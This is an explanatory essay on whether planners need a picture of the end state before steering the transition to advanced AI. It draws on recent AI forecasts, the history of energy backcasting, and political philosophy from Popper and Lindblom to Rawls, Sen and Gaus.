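# Must the destination be known before planning the transition to advanced AI?

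## What it means to plan from an end state

Planning for advanced AI means choosing laws, company policies and research priorities for a period in which AI systems may match and then surpass people at most intellectual work. Governments, AI companies and research groups all do some of this planning, and they disagree about where it should begin. Some planners want to describe the society that should exist after the transition, and then look for steps that lead there. Others would start with immediate problems and let the people who will live in the eventual society decide what it should be like.

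In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander complained, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, that the policies on offer amount to regulating a little more, regulating a little less, or reacting to events as they come. He argued that none of these is enough, because anyone who wants to regulate or react has to know what they are aiming for. He had an interest in the matter because he was introducing Plan A, a year-by-year account of a good transition running to 2040, and had written parts of it.

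Six months earlier, the philosopher William MacAskill had warned against aiming at an ideal society at all. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he wrote that thinkers since Plato have confidently described perfect societies, many of which look dystopian to later readers. He expects our descendants to think no better of any utopia we design today.

MacAskill and Alexander disagree less than they seem to. MacAskill also rejects the purely reactive approach, which Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering, and Alexander never claims that an aim has to be a perfect society. Much of their disagreement depends on how much a planner must know to "know what you're aiming for", and on how the planner wants to use that knowledge.

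### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work that people do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. An end state is the lasting condition of society that a transition is meant to reach. A path is the sequence of decisions and conditions that leads there from the present. A treaty on AI chips, the years it is in force and the research people do in those years would all be parts of a path.

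A waystation is an intermediate state that planners choose because good end states can be reached from it. MacAskill compares it to high ground for lost hikers, who can sensibly climb to a viewpoint before they know where they should go. He calls a waystation "viatopia" if it puts society on track for a nearly ideal future.

A stable state tends to persist, or to restore itself after a disturbance, whether or not it is good. For example, five housemates scrub their kitchen on Sunday evening. All of them prefer it clean, but each saves ten minutes by leaving a pan in the sink, and does so more readily once someone else has. The clean state is therefore unstable, and by Wednesday the kitchen is filthy. The filthy state is stable even though nobody likes it, because a housemate who washes everything on Thursday finds the sink full again on Friday and gives up. A rota with fines could make the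 clean kitchen last without changing what the housemates like.

An end state is stable by definition. A planner who describes a good society therefore also has to show that it would last, because otherwise it is only a stage on the way to something else. Stability alone does not make a society good, since a dictatorship that nobody can remove is also very stable. Models of long-run change give the idea a mathematical form, but the everyday sense is enough for the dispute between Alexander and MacAskill.

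### What counts as a clear picture

People who ask for a clear picture of the future may want different amounts of detail. The most detailed picture is a blueprint of one working society, which covers who governs, who owns the machines, how people spend their days, and which decisions AI systems may make.

A planner can define the end state more loosely, as any society that meets certain conditions. Very different societies could qualify. MacAskill's essay contains a list of such conditions, adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls, whose "primary goods" are things that rational people want whatever else they want. MacAskill's equivalents for whole societies include material abundance, the ability to coordinate to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He offers them as marks of a good waystation and calls the list provisional, but a planner could test end states the same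 way.

The least demanding way to specify an end state is to list outcomes to avoid. Alexander thinks two such outcomes, oligarchy and extinction, are likely if AI development runs out of control.

A blueprint specifies one lasting condition in which society could end up. A class of acceptable outcomes covers every lasting condition that has certain features in common. A list of outcomes to avoid also defines a class of acceptable outcomes, but a huge one, because it accepts every condition not on the list, including many that nobody has examined. Suppose everyone is safe and well fed but lives under the permanent supervision of machines that no one may question. That world passes Alexander's two tests, because humanity has survived and no small group of people rules.

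A worse problem is that ruling out the bad outcomes may leave none that people can reach. Zvi Mowshowitz raises this in *AI #197*, an issue of his weekly AI newsletter, when he discusses a handover, meaning the transfer of final decisions from humans to AI systems. He opposes a handover and is glad that many others do. But he also thinks that strong forces will push towards one, and that once a superintelligence exists, every known alternative looks even worse in some way. He therefore argues that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan." If he is right about the alternatives, ruling out more outcomes does not help. Either somebody has to describe at least one acceptable outcome and show that people could reach it, or developers should stop trying to build superintelligence, which is what he would prefer.

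Blueprints have the opposite weakness. MacAskill's argument from the record of past utopias applies most strongly to them, because a planner who picks a single member of *S* can be wrong in many ways, and if the plan succeeds, later generations inherit the mistake. The objection is weaker against a class of acceptable outcomes, but it still applies. For example, material abundance is first on MacAskill's own list, and many medieval monks would have considered it a danger to the soul.

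### What the picture is for

How much detail about the end state a planner needs depends on how it will be used. One use is to find a feasible path. David Duvenaud, who holds a chair at the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, helped convene a workshop in July 2025 on what civilisation might settle into after AGI. In the institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, he said that there was still "basically no plan or positive vision out there", and that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected after AGI. Since he was looking for a trajectory, an attractive description of life in 2060 would not meet his complaint unless it included a believable way of getting there.

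Path-finding probably needs more detail than any other use. To check that a step leads towards a destination, the planner has to know what must be in place just before arrival. "A very low risk of catastrophe" gives the planner almost nothing to work back from until someone specifies who controls the weapons and who can switch off the AI systems. But the planner can settle some details, such as who commands the army, and leave others open, such as how people will spend their time. Duvenaud regretted not pressing his speakers for more precise hypotheses about the future, even implausible ones. Precise hypotheses would have shown outsiders how undeveloped the thinking is, and they are also easier to refute.

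An end state can also help rank the choices available now. MacAskill's example is whether society should speed up AI development, to cure diseases and create abundance sooner, or slow it down and invest in wisdom, security and the ability to coordinate. Solving the most urgent problem first does not settle this, because the transition will bring many huge problems at once and a measure that eases one may worsen another. He worries that this piecemeal approach would favour short-term wins over good long-term outcomes.

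A defender of piecemeal reform could reply that planners can rank steps by how easily people could reverse them, and take the reversible ones first, without having a destination in mind. This rule is reasonable but less neutral than it looks, because keeping many futures open is one of the conditions that MacAskill lists for a society able to steer itself well. A reformer who always prefers the reversible step has therefore already accepted part of the direction he favors.

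Alexander has a different ranking in mind. The reason he best remembers for publishing Plan A is that it should serve as a "floor". He says that when a politician proposes to ban data centres, gut safety rules to compete with China, or retrain workers, voters should ask whether the politician has any vision of where it all ends up, and whether that vision is as good as Plan A. Even someone who thinks Plan A will never happen can use it as a standard of comparison.

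Planners can often rank policies without describing the end state they want. If one policy raises the risk of extinction and brings no offsetting benefit, they can reject it using only a list of outcomes to avoid. That list is not enough when two policies carry about the same risk of disaster but would lead to different outcomes. Planners then need some account of what makes one outcome better than the other.

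The remaining use is political, because a picture of the end can give people a common aim. Alexander borrows the economist Milton Friedman's idea that real political change happens only in crises, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready will shape what comes next. But too much detail can put people off. Alexander reports that Plan A leaves the far future to an epilogue and a supplement because its team feared that Washington policymakers would balk at descriptions of the auctions that would allocate galaxies. A vague picture, however, can hide disagreement, since almost everyone can support abundance without agreeing on who will own the machines.

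When the different uses of an end state are separated, the two 2026 arguments conflict less than their wording suggests. Alexander makes a good case that voters and officials need something to compare proposals with and something to use in an emergency, but he does not show that it must be a blueprint of the final society. MacAskill's objection applies to a blueprint used as a target. It is much weaker against a blueprint used as a worked example, which people study to see whether a good outcome is possible at all and can then abandon.

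### How much time planners have

Both methods take time. Piecemeal reform works when mistakes show up early enough to correct, while a picture of the end state takes time to draw and more time to agree on. MacAskill cites the speed of the change as a reason society cannot muddle through, but that speed also leaves less time to design an end state. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) described as a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI has not settled on a destination beyond this step. It conceded that it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, and it left open whether to pursue rapid self-improvement at all.

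Some newer forecasts are shorter still. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Within days, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, shortened their own forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean roughly that a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human team without AI. Before this update, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance of it before 2029.

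METR's estimate should be treated with some caution. The blogger invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, points out that Anthropic did not let METR share many important data points, and that a company about to go public benefits from appearing to make fast progress. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that records of real work inside OpenAI and Google show much weaker abilities than benchmarks and forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. The November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* contains evidence of both fast progress and limited current abilities. By October, agents were completing an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own. Those rates are poor for a replacement for human staff, but they are up from 23% and 13% in March.

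The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, gives the best-documented slow forecast, based on a panel survey from that April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, who have strong prediction records, had a median of 2047.

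Comparing 2050 with 2027 exaggerates the disagreement because the dates refer to different milestones. The panel's AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks and at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An automated AI researcher could arrive well before that. The panel also answered before METR's report, and its near-term forecasts already looked too slow. Its experts expected AI to manage software tasks of 3.4 hours, with 80% success, by the end of 2026, but METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey had closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it the most, while experts did somewhat better. Demis Hassabis,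 who runs Google DeepMind, told Axios in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years off. By October 2026, he had moved his estimate to 2028 or 2029, as Tom's Guide reported in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

None of this gives a planner a date for the crucial events. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He concludes that a plan is bad if it presumes more time than that, or if it presumes the crucial events come in 2027 and has no fallback if they come later. A blueprint that governments would need ten years to agree on fails his test if the events come early, and an emergency halt with no account of what people should do during it would struggle if they come late.

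## Energy planning that starts from the desired end

Energy planners faced the question of where to begin planning fifty years ago, and they had more time to answer it than AI planners may have. The power stations a government orders this year will affect how people heat their homes for decades. The usual practice was to forecast demand and build enough to meet it. In backcasting, the planner instead describes a desired future first and then works backwards to the present. Backcasting is the most developed method of planning from an end state, and people can check its record.

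### Lovins's two paths

In *Energy Strategy* (1976), Amory Lovins, a physicist working for Friends of the Earth, compared two futures for the United States over the next fifty years. Americans then used about 75 quads of energy a year (a quad is a quadrillion British thermal units), and most official projections put the figure at 130 to 170 by 2000. Building for that demand, which Lovins called the "hard" path, would require 450 to 800 nuclear reactors, 500 to 800 huge coal-fired power stations and at least a thousand new coal mines by 2000. On his alternative, the "soft" path, demand would reach about 95 quads in 2000 and then slowly fall, and renewable sources would meet nearly all of it by 2025.

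He began with what people use energy for. By his figures, 58% of the energy that Americans consumed at the point of use went on heat and 38% on motion. Only about 8% went to jobs that really needed electricity. A power station turns three units of fuel into one unit of electricity and two of waste heat, so building a new station to heat houses wastes most of the fuel. A planner who begins with a forecast of electricity demand may miss this, because the forecast already includes the wasteful uses.

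Working backwards also changed what Lovins recommended for the years in between. He wanted to burn coal for a time, mostly in small modern burners, and to heat neighbourhoods from shared hot-water tanks. Fossil fuels could heat the tanks at first, and solar collectors could do so later. An engineer in 1976 with no picture of 2025 would have had much less reason to prefer a neighbourhood tank to a large central plant.

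Lovins was definite about the direction, but his end state was a range of acceptable outcomes, only partly specified in numbers. He thought nobody would have to commit to the details of the 2025 energy economy before 2000, and that readers could decide largely by asking which path they preferred for the years up to then. He also left open how far people would change the way they lived, which he expected to take many years of trial and error.

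He still wanted an early choice, because he thought the two paths excluded each other. Money, time and infrastructure committed to the hard path would make the soft one steadily harder to take. He also argued that the soft system would last better, because many small and varied sources can survive a failure, whereas the hard path depends on exacting technical and social conditions that must all hold indefinitely. That is mostly an argument about engineering, and it doesn't guarantee that a later government would not go back to coal.

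### Robinson's six steps

John Robinson, who worked in Canada, turned this reasoning into a procedure and gave it its name in *Energy backcasting* (1982). By the time of *Futures under glass* (1990) he was proposing it for national problems of environment and development, over periods of 20 to 100 years. Jaco Quist (2007), in *Backcasting for a sustainable future*, a dissertation at Delft University of Technology, lists the steps of the 1990 version. Slightly expanded, they are:

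1. Determine the objectives of the study.
2. Specify the goals, constraints and targets that the future has to meet.
3. Describe the present system, including the materials that flow through it.
4. Specify the exogenous variables, meaning whatever the plan has to take as given, such as population growth.
5. Construct scenarios of a future that meets the goals.
6. Analyse the impacts of each scenario, and revise it if it is physically inconsistent or does avoidable harm.

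In the 1982 version, the central step was to model the whole economy in its final state and derive the demand for energy from that model. This takes a lot of numerical detail, since estimating a country's energy needs requires assumptions about its homes and factories. But Robinson's purpose, as Quist reports, was to compare how feasible different futures were and how each would affect society, politics and the environment, not to produce blueprints. A planner could run the procedure for three incompatible futures and recommend none of them, or run it for a future that everyone wants to avoid.

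Planners set goals before they fully describe the present, because studying the existing system first may lead them to scale back their goals to fit it. The Swedish researcher Karl Dreborg argued in 1996 that people's sense of what is possible can be a major obstacle to change.

Robinson's procedure takes its goals as given and does not specify who should choose them. He later tried to fix this in a project on the Georgia Basin in western Canada, where residents used a computer model to build futures for their region, saw the consequences and changed their choices if they disliked the result. They could work out what they wanted while they planned, which is closer to how people form goals than listing them in advance.

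Quist concluded that the least developed part of backcasting is the backward step that gives the method its name. *Transition Scenarios via Backcasting* likewise finds little specific guidance on how to build the path, and cites Dreborg's view that backcasting "should rather be seen as a general approach than as a method". One recipe it reports has three instructions: choose a vision, identify obstacles and opportunities, and define milestones. Backcasting therefore offers less of a ready-made technique for planning the AI transition than its name suggests.

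### A 90% cut in 25 years

With a measurable goal, however, some of the backward step is simple arithmetic. Suppose a country wants to cut its yearly carbon dioxide emissions by 90% within 25 years, and that emissions fall by the same proportion *r* each year. Then (1 − *r*)^25 = 0.1, so *r* is about 8.8%. If the government waits five years while emissions stay level, 20 years remain, so (1 − *r*)^20 = 0.1 and the necessary fall rises to about 10.9% a year.

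The planner now has milestones. On the prompt path, emissions should be at 63% of today's level after five years, 40% after ten and 16% after twenty. The planner can also easily test proposals. For example, a cut of 5% every year would leave emissions at 28% of today's level after 25 years, nearly three times the target.

The target can also be a reason to reject decisions that look sensible today. A coal-fired plant that opens next year and runs for forty years will still be burning coal in year 25. Either its emissions have to fit within the remaining tenth, or its owners have to close it early and lose money. A planner who only asks whether the country will need more electricity next year could easily approve the plant.

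The same arithmetic shows a flaw in the target. Both paths end at the same yearly rate of emissions, but the prompt path emits the equivalent of about 9.8 years of today's emissions along the way and the delayed path about 12.8, nearly a third more. Because carbon dioxide accumulates, the paths lead to different climates. A planner who notices this can replace the target with a cap on total emissions. Because the target is a number, people can find such a mistake before they have pursued it for 25 years.

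The planner still needs the rest of Robinson's procedure to work out how to achieve a fall of 8.8% a year and whether voters would tolerate it.

### When the method suits a problem

Quist summarises Dreborg's five conditions under which backcasting is especially useful. The problem should be complex and persistent, and it should require major change. Dominant trends should be part of the problem. The problem should also involve externalities, meaning costs that fall on people outside a transaction, which markets do not handle well. Finally, the time horizon should be long enough for radical alternatives to develop.

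The AI transition is complex, and most people who plan for it think it calls for major change. Competition between companies and between states is a dominant trend, and on many accounts it is part of the problem because it rewards whoever moves fastest. The transition also involves externalities. If a developer takes a small risk of catastrophe, its shareholders collect the profits while everyone else shares the risk.

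The time horizon makes the fit with AI doubtful. Lovins looked fifty years ahead and thought converting a whole country's cities to district heating would take 30 to 40 years. If AGI arrives around 2050, as the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expects, AI planners have about 24 years, which is just inside Robinson's range. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, their time horizon is far outside that range.

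A short horizon need not rule out backcasting, because Dreborg's condition is meant to give alternatives time to develop, and some develop quickly. A legislature could pass an audit law in months. An international inspectorate would probably take years, and so would a new way of sharing income in an economy where few people work. Backcasting from 2030 could still show that the inspectorate has to come before other measures, but it could not include a measure that takes 15 years.

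### What became of the plans

Lovins's plan can't be scored against events the way a forecast can, because it was a backcast, which describes what could happen if people chose it, and the United States never adopted it as a whole. Still, RMI, the institute Lovins co-founded, said in 2012 that the country was using half the energy it would have used at 1975 levels of energy productivity, and that this closely matched his soft-path graph. RMI has an obvious interest in that result, and energy use per dollar of output can also fall for reasons that have little to do with his plan, such as factories moving abroad.

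On the supply side, though, RMI itself conceded that the country still relied on fossil fuels, which Lovins's graph had shown giving way to renewables after 2000. Penn State's *'Soft' and 'Hard' Energy Paths* adds that his graph of the hard path did not include the boom in shale gas, which took much of the market from coal. American demand was thus roughly what the soft path had projected, but fossil fuels met much of it. This counts against Lovins's claim that the two paths excluded each other, although the hundreds of reactors on the hard path were never built either.

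The low demand figure is also weak evidence for backcasting. Lovins reported that the Institute for Energy Analysis at Oak Ridge had already, in June 1976, put demand in 2000 at 101 to 126 quads, with the lower end more likely. Its analysts got close to his 95 by looking harder at population and economic trends, and with a much more modest conservation programme. Lovins added a worked alternative to the hard path. He later recalled that by the autumn of 1976 the hard path was starting to look too costly, dirty and slow, but nobody had put forward a coherent alternative. Alexander hopes a ready plan will help in that kind of situation. Lovins's plan was still controversial, and critics soon filled a collection of ten essays, *Soft vs hard energy paths*, with replies such as "A Path Too Soft to Travel".

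Dutch planners provided a more systematic test. From 1993 the government ran a programme on sustainable technology that set its goals before any project began: society should meet its needs with twenty times the environmental efficiency, within about 40 years. Quist, Thissen and Vergragt (2011), in *The impact and spin-off of participatory backcasting*, examined what such projects had led to years later, and Quist's dissertation gives the evidence in detail. He compared three:

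- Novel Protein Foods, which ran from 1993 to 1997, looked for alternatives to meat. According to TU Delft (2007), its vision was that such foods would replace 40% of meat by 2040. Thirty researchers and nine institutes took part, and the government and companies paid.
- Multiple Sustainable Land-use, in the same years, tried to combine farming with nature, recreation and water management.
- Sustainable Household Nutrition, from 1998 to 2000, approached food from the point of view of households and belonged to an international project.

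Five to ten years after the projects, Quist used in-depth interviews and printed and online records to look for follow-up in research, business, government and the wider public. The household project had led to very little. The meat and land-use projects had led to new activities in all four areas. Companies had put their own money into developing and selling meat alternatives, though public funds paid for most of the follow-up overall. These activities were all still small. Quist calls them niches and sees them as possible first steps towards a different food system.

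All three projects produced at least one desirable vision and a list of next steps, and in all three the participants came to see the problem differently. Those features therefore cannot explain why two projects had a lasting effect and one did not. According to Quist, it helped if senior people in the participating organisations protected the project, if somebody championed the vision, and if partners contributed money as well as attending. Working with several visions rather than one hindered follow-up, as did a strong focus on academic results.

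These findings come from three of several dozen Dutch projects, with no comparison group that had planned without a vision. Quist had worked on a meat-alternatives project in the Dutch programme and had conducted the household project himself, so he was partly judging his own work, although the household project came out worst. He traced activities that the visions had inspired, but did not show that their goals, such as the Dutch eating 40% less meat in 2040, would be met. The evidence supports the modest conclusion that a picture of the end can help people organise, provided that somebody with money and authority adopts it.

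### Visions that change along the way

Jan Rotmans, René Kemp and Derk Loorbach developed a related Dutch approach, transition management, which treats the vision as provisional. People from government, business, research and public interest groups agree on a problem and sketch several desirable futures. They then run small experiments that might lead towards those futures, and use the results to revise both the futures and the experiments. Robinson's planner also revises, but on paper before anyone acts, whereas much of the revision in transition management comes after people have tried something. The Dutch government adopted the approach and applied it to the country's energy supply.

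This answers part of MacAskill's objection to utopias, because later participants can correct the vision they inherit. Quist found that something similar happened in his cases without anyone planning it. The visions kept their general direction for years, while the people who adopted them changed some elements to suit their work.

Transition management works towards several visions at once to keep options open, but in Quist's comparison a single vision led to more follow-up. Three cases cannot settle the matter, but the result is plausible because a company is more willing to invest in a future if it expects others to invest in the same one. AI planners face the same trade-off, since a plan that keeps many futures open may attract fewer people who will work for any of them.

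Revising the vision also depends on getting results in time to use them. An energy ministry can install heat pumps in one town, wait three winters and then decide about the rest of the country. A government can similarly test audit rules on today's AI systems, but it cannot be sure that the rules would work on systems far more capable than the auditors.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

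Energy targets are measurable, and the means to reach them largely exist. Lovins argued in 1976 that a largely or wholly solar economy needed only demonstrated technologies that were economic or nearly so. His critics could dispute his costs and timetable, but both sides understood the technology. But an AI planner who works backwards from a safe superintelligence soon reaches a step that nobody knows how to take. OpenAI has conceded this about full recursive self-improvement.

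Planners can sometimes choose a number to represent a vague goal. Sustainability is also a vague and disputed ideal, and Quist accepts that nobody knows exactly what it is, but the Dutch programme made it workable by using the factor of twenty. AI planners could try the same, for instance by requiring that the yearly risk of catastrophe stay below one in ten thousand. But no instrument measures that risk, and estimates differ enormously. Officials can count advanced chips or income per person, but these measures leave out who holds power and whether anyone can remove them.

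Backcasting is still useful for parts of an AI plan that have definite conditions and known lead times. Suppose a treaty requires inspections before any company may train a superintelligence, and recruiting and training the inspectors takes three years. Recruitment then has to begin at least three years before the first such training run, whatever kind of society people want afterwards.

Robinson's procedure is harder to apply to the final society, because it needs goals before it can start. An energy ministry can set goals without settling how people ought to live, since almost everyone wants a warm house. Planners for a society after AGI would first have to settle questions such as what people are for when nobody needs their labour. People disagree about that now, and a better method of working backwards would not resolve the disagreement.

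## Reform with and without a picture of the ideal society

An energy ministry can agree on a target more easily than reformers of a whole society can. Since the 1940s, philosophers and political scientists have argued about whether reformers need a picture of the ideal society, and much of the disagreement about planning for AI repeats that argument.

### Popper and Lindblom on small steps

Karl Popper wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) after fascism had spread to his native Austria. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he wanted to explain the origin and nature of totalitarianism. Chapter 9 criticizes what he calls utopian engineering, in which a reformer must work out the ideal state before doing anything practical. The argument for it is that rational people choose a goal before they choose the means, and Popper finds this attractive and therefore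 dangerous. His piecemeal engineer tries to find and fight the worst evils people suffer now. The piecemeal engineer may have an ideal society in mind, but does not use it to choose the next reform.

Popper gives several reasons for preferring reform without a picture of the ideal society. People find it easier to agree that mass unemployment is bad than to agree on the ideal society, and he knows of no rational method for settling disputes about ultimate ends. Reformers with different blueprints can therefore settle their dispute only by force. *The Politics of Democracy*, a 1951 review of the book, also quotes his view that a blueprint for rebuilding a whole society "demands a strong centralized rule of a few". Any large reconstruction upsets people, so these few have to ignore many complaints, including those that would show the plan is failing. The work is also likely to outlast them,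 and if their successors prefer a different ideal, people will have suffered for the old one for nothing.

Popper also thinks reformers learn more from small changes. A government that changes its unemployment insurance can watch what happens and adjust the scheme. A mistake also does limited damage. If the government changes fifty institutions in one year, nobody can tell which change caused which result. Piecemeal reforms can still be ambitious, and Popper's examples include health insurance and budgets designed to prevent depressions, which were large reforms in 1945.

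His criticism also applies to people who have no blueprint. In the review's account, Marx believed that history would create the concrete forms of the new society, so he discouraged research into how its institutions should work, yet he still asked people to make sacrifices for that society. An AI developer who expects superintelligence to sort out the future, and accepts serious risks now to reach it, would be in much the same position.

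Popper mainly feared concentrated power. Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist, reached a similar conclusion by looking at how officials make decisions. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), he imagines an administrator responsible for inflation policy. The administrator could list every relevant value, such as full employment, reasonable business profits and the protection of small savings, rank them, and score every possible policy against the list. Lindblom thought people could do this only for very simple problems. A real administrator would aim mostly at steady prices, consider a few policies close to existing ones, and predict their effects from the results of earlier small steps.

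Limited time and information are part of the reason, but Lindblom also doubted that people can rank their values in advance. An administrator who is asked whether jobs matter more than steady prices can't give a useful answer until someone specifies how many jobs and how much inflation. The University of Utah's *Muddling Through* reproduces his comparison of the two methods, and the first difference it lists is that people using the method he defends choose their goals and analyse their policies together. If Lindblom is right, Robinson's backcasting procedure requires planners to specify goals before they can know them. Robinson's later project in the Georgia Basin largely avoids this problem.

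Lindblom's method also lets people with different ideals act together without the delay of debating the ideal society. He pointed out that liberals and conservatives in Congress both supported extending old-age insurance, liberals because they wanted a stronger welfare state and conservatives because they hoped unions would then demand less from private pension plans.

An administrator who considers so little will leave out important consequences. Lindblom answers, in a passage quoted in *Assessing incrementalism*, that every important interest has a watchdog, and that bargaining among the watchdogs covers more of society's values than any one analyst could. This answer is weakest for people who cannot bargain, including everyone not yet born, and they have the most at stake in a transition to advanced AI. Lindblom himself admitted another weakness, that his method can miss excellent policies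 simply because no chain of earlier steps leads to them.

### Whether a comparison needs the ideal

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls starts with what he calls ideal theory, which identifies the principles that would govern a perfectly just society if everyone complied with them and circumstances were favourable. Rawls knew that tyranny and poverty were more pressing, but he believed that ideal theory was the only basis for understanding such problems systematically. Nonideal theory deals with how to get from an unjust society to a just one, and in Rawls's view it has no aim until someone has identified the ideal.

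Rawls's ideal gives reformers some guidance. Because he ranks equal basic liberties above economic equality, a follower who could restore either the right to vote or a fairer distribution of income would usually begin with the vote. But the ideal leaves much open, since Rawls thought that both a democracy with widely spread private property and a liberal form of socialism could satisfy his principles. He also asked whether such a society would last, and spent much of the final part of *A Theory of Justice* on whether people who grow up under just institutions would come to support them. Popper and Lindblom had less need to ask this, since they expected reformers to keep correcting the institutions they built.

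The economist Amartya Sen replied in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that, for choosing policies, "the identification of fully just social arrangements is neither necessary nor sufficient" (quoted in Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice*, 2010). In his best-known illustration, someone who wants to know whether Kilimanjaro is taller than Denali can measure both, and gains nothing from learning that Everest is taller than either. Kamm, in *Sen on Justice and Rights*, reports a similar example in which a critic can rank a Picasso against a Van Gogh without knowing what the perfect picture would be.

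Sen uses an example about wine to show that knowing the ideal is not sufficient either. A man who likes red wine best and white wine second may prefer either to a mixture of the two, even though the mixture resembles red wine more closely than white wine does. Similarly, a society can share many features with the ideal and still be a bad place to live, so knowing the ideal doesn't tell a reformer how to rank the societies that fall short of it.

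As Kamm explains, Sen accepts incomplete rankings, in which some comparisons have a clear answer and others have none. He thinks people can still recognise and remove particular injustices. In *The Idea of Justice*, a lecture with the same title as the book, Sen (2008) gives the example of Mahbub ul Haq, the economist behind the UN's *Human Development Reports*. Haq fought poverty and argued against the arms race in South Asia but never theorised about justice. Sen suspects that Haq did not want theory to distract him from the practical work.

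A. John Simmons, a political philosopher, defended Rawls in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010). He argued that climbers who want to reach the highest summit cannot choose between two lower peaks by height alone, because the taller one may be a dead end. Height decides the choice only if both peaks lie on equally feasible routes to the top.

In a country where most workers have no health insurance, the government could subsidise insurance through employers, which would cover millions of people next year, or start a small public scheme that would cover far fewer. Judged by next year's results, the subsidy is better. But it would also create a group of insurers and satisfied employees who would lose from a universal scheme and would fight it. If universal cover is the goal, the subsidy may be a step away from it, even though it helps more people at first.

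A defender of Sen can reasonably reply that the government should compare the options by everything they lead to, including the lobby. The government would need to know what each step will make possible or impossible later, but it wouldn't need a picture of a perfectly just society. Simmons also concedes that people may be able to head for the Himalayas for a while and choose between Everest and K2 only when they reach India. Both positions therefore require knowledge of the routes ahead. They differ over whether anyone can assess those routes without knowing the final goal, which depends partly on how much one reform changes the value of another.

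### When reforms depend on each other

Economists had already shown that reforms can interact badly. In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that if an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for the best possible outcome, meeting the remaining conditions is generally not the best policy.

Suppose that only one factory sells a certain chemical. To sell *Q* tonnes it has to charge 100 − *Q* dollars a tonne. Each tonne costs $20 to make and does $48 of damage to a river, which the factory does not pay for. The factory has no competitors and it pollutes for free, so a government might want to correct both problems. The net gain to society, after subtracting production costs and damage from what the chemical is worth to customers, is 32*Q* − *Q*²/2 dollars. Output and net gain under each policy are:

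| | No pollution tax | Tax of $48 a tonne |
|---|---|---|
| One seller | 40 tonnes, gain of $480 | 16 tonnes, gain of $384 |
| Many competing sellers | 80 tonnes, loss of $640 | 32 tonnes, gain of $512 |

The monopolist restricts output to keep the price high, and that happens to protect the river. If the government only breaks up the monopoly, output and pollution double, and the gain of $480 becomes a loss of $640. If it only taxes pollution, output falls too far and the gain shrinks to $384. Both reforms together raise the gain to $512. A government that followed Popper's advice too literally, changing one institution at a time and keeping only what helped, would try each reform, undo it, and conclude that it should leave the factory alone.

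*Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* summarizes the theorem as follows: when an economy has two or more such faults, removing one will not necessarily help, and adding another might. The paper criticizes the theory as an exercise in "filling imaginary economic boxes". But the mathematics does not depend on markets, and *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* extends the result to the choice of moral and political principles. If a society cannot fully satisfy one principle of justice, it may do better not to aim at the others in their original form.

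The theorem implies that Rawls's followers cannot assume a society becomes more just as it adopts more features of the ideal, a point Sen's wine example also illustrates. Piecemeal reformers cannot assume that removing one evil helps, since it may have been keeping another in check. They can still handle a case like the factory by studying the monopoly and the pollution together. To do this they need to know which problems interact, but not what the ideal economy looks like. Popper could have accepted the two measures as a single reform.

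Gerald Gaus, an American political philosopher, extended the idea from pairs of reforms to whole societies in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). He imagines every possible society as a point in a landscape, with similar societies close together and more just ones higher up. A reformer who always takes the best available step climbs until no neighbouring society is better. If the landscape has only one peak, the reformer will reach it. In a rugged landscape, which has many peaks, the reformer will probably stop at a local one, a society better than all its neighbours but worse than some further away.

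How rugged the landscape is depends on how strongly institutions interact. If a society can have or lack each of twenty institutions, there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible societies, and each has twenty neighbours that differ from it in one institution. If every institution adds or subtracts a fixed amount of justice regardless of the others, the landscape has one peak, and Sen's comparisons will lead to it. If instead the interactions are so strong that a society's justice is unrelated to that of its neighbours, each society has a 1 in 21 chance of being more just than all twenty of them, so about 50,000 of the million are peaks. A picture of the best society would then be little help in reaching it, because societies one reform short of it could be terrible.

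Gaus expects real societies to fall between these extremes. In *Political Philosophy as the Study of Complex Normative Systems* (2018), he restates his result that if institutions are "coupled", meaning that the justice of one depends on the others, reformers will almost certainly have to choose at some point between local improvement and the ideal. He calls this "The Choice". The *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017) quotes him as saying that reformers must weigh "relatively certain (perhaps large) local improvements in justice" against a much less certain pursuit of something better.

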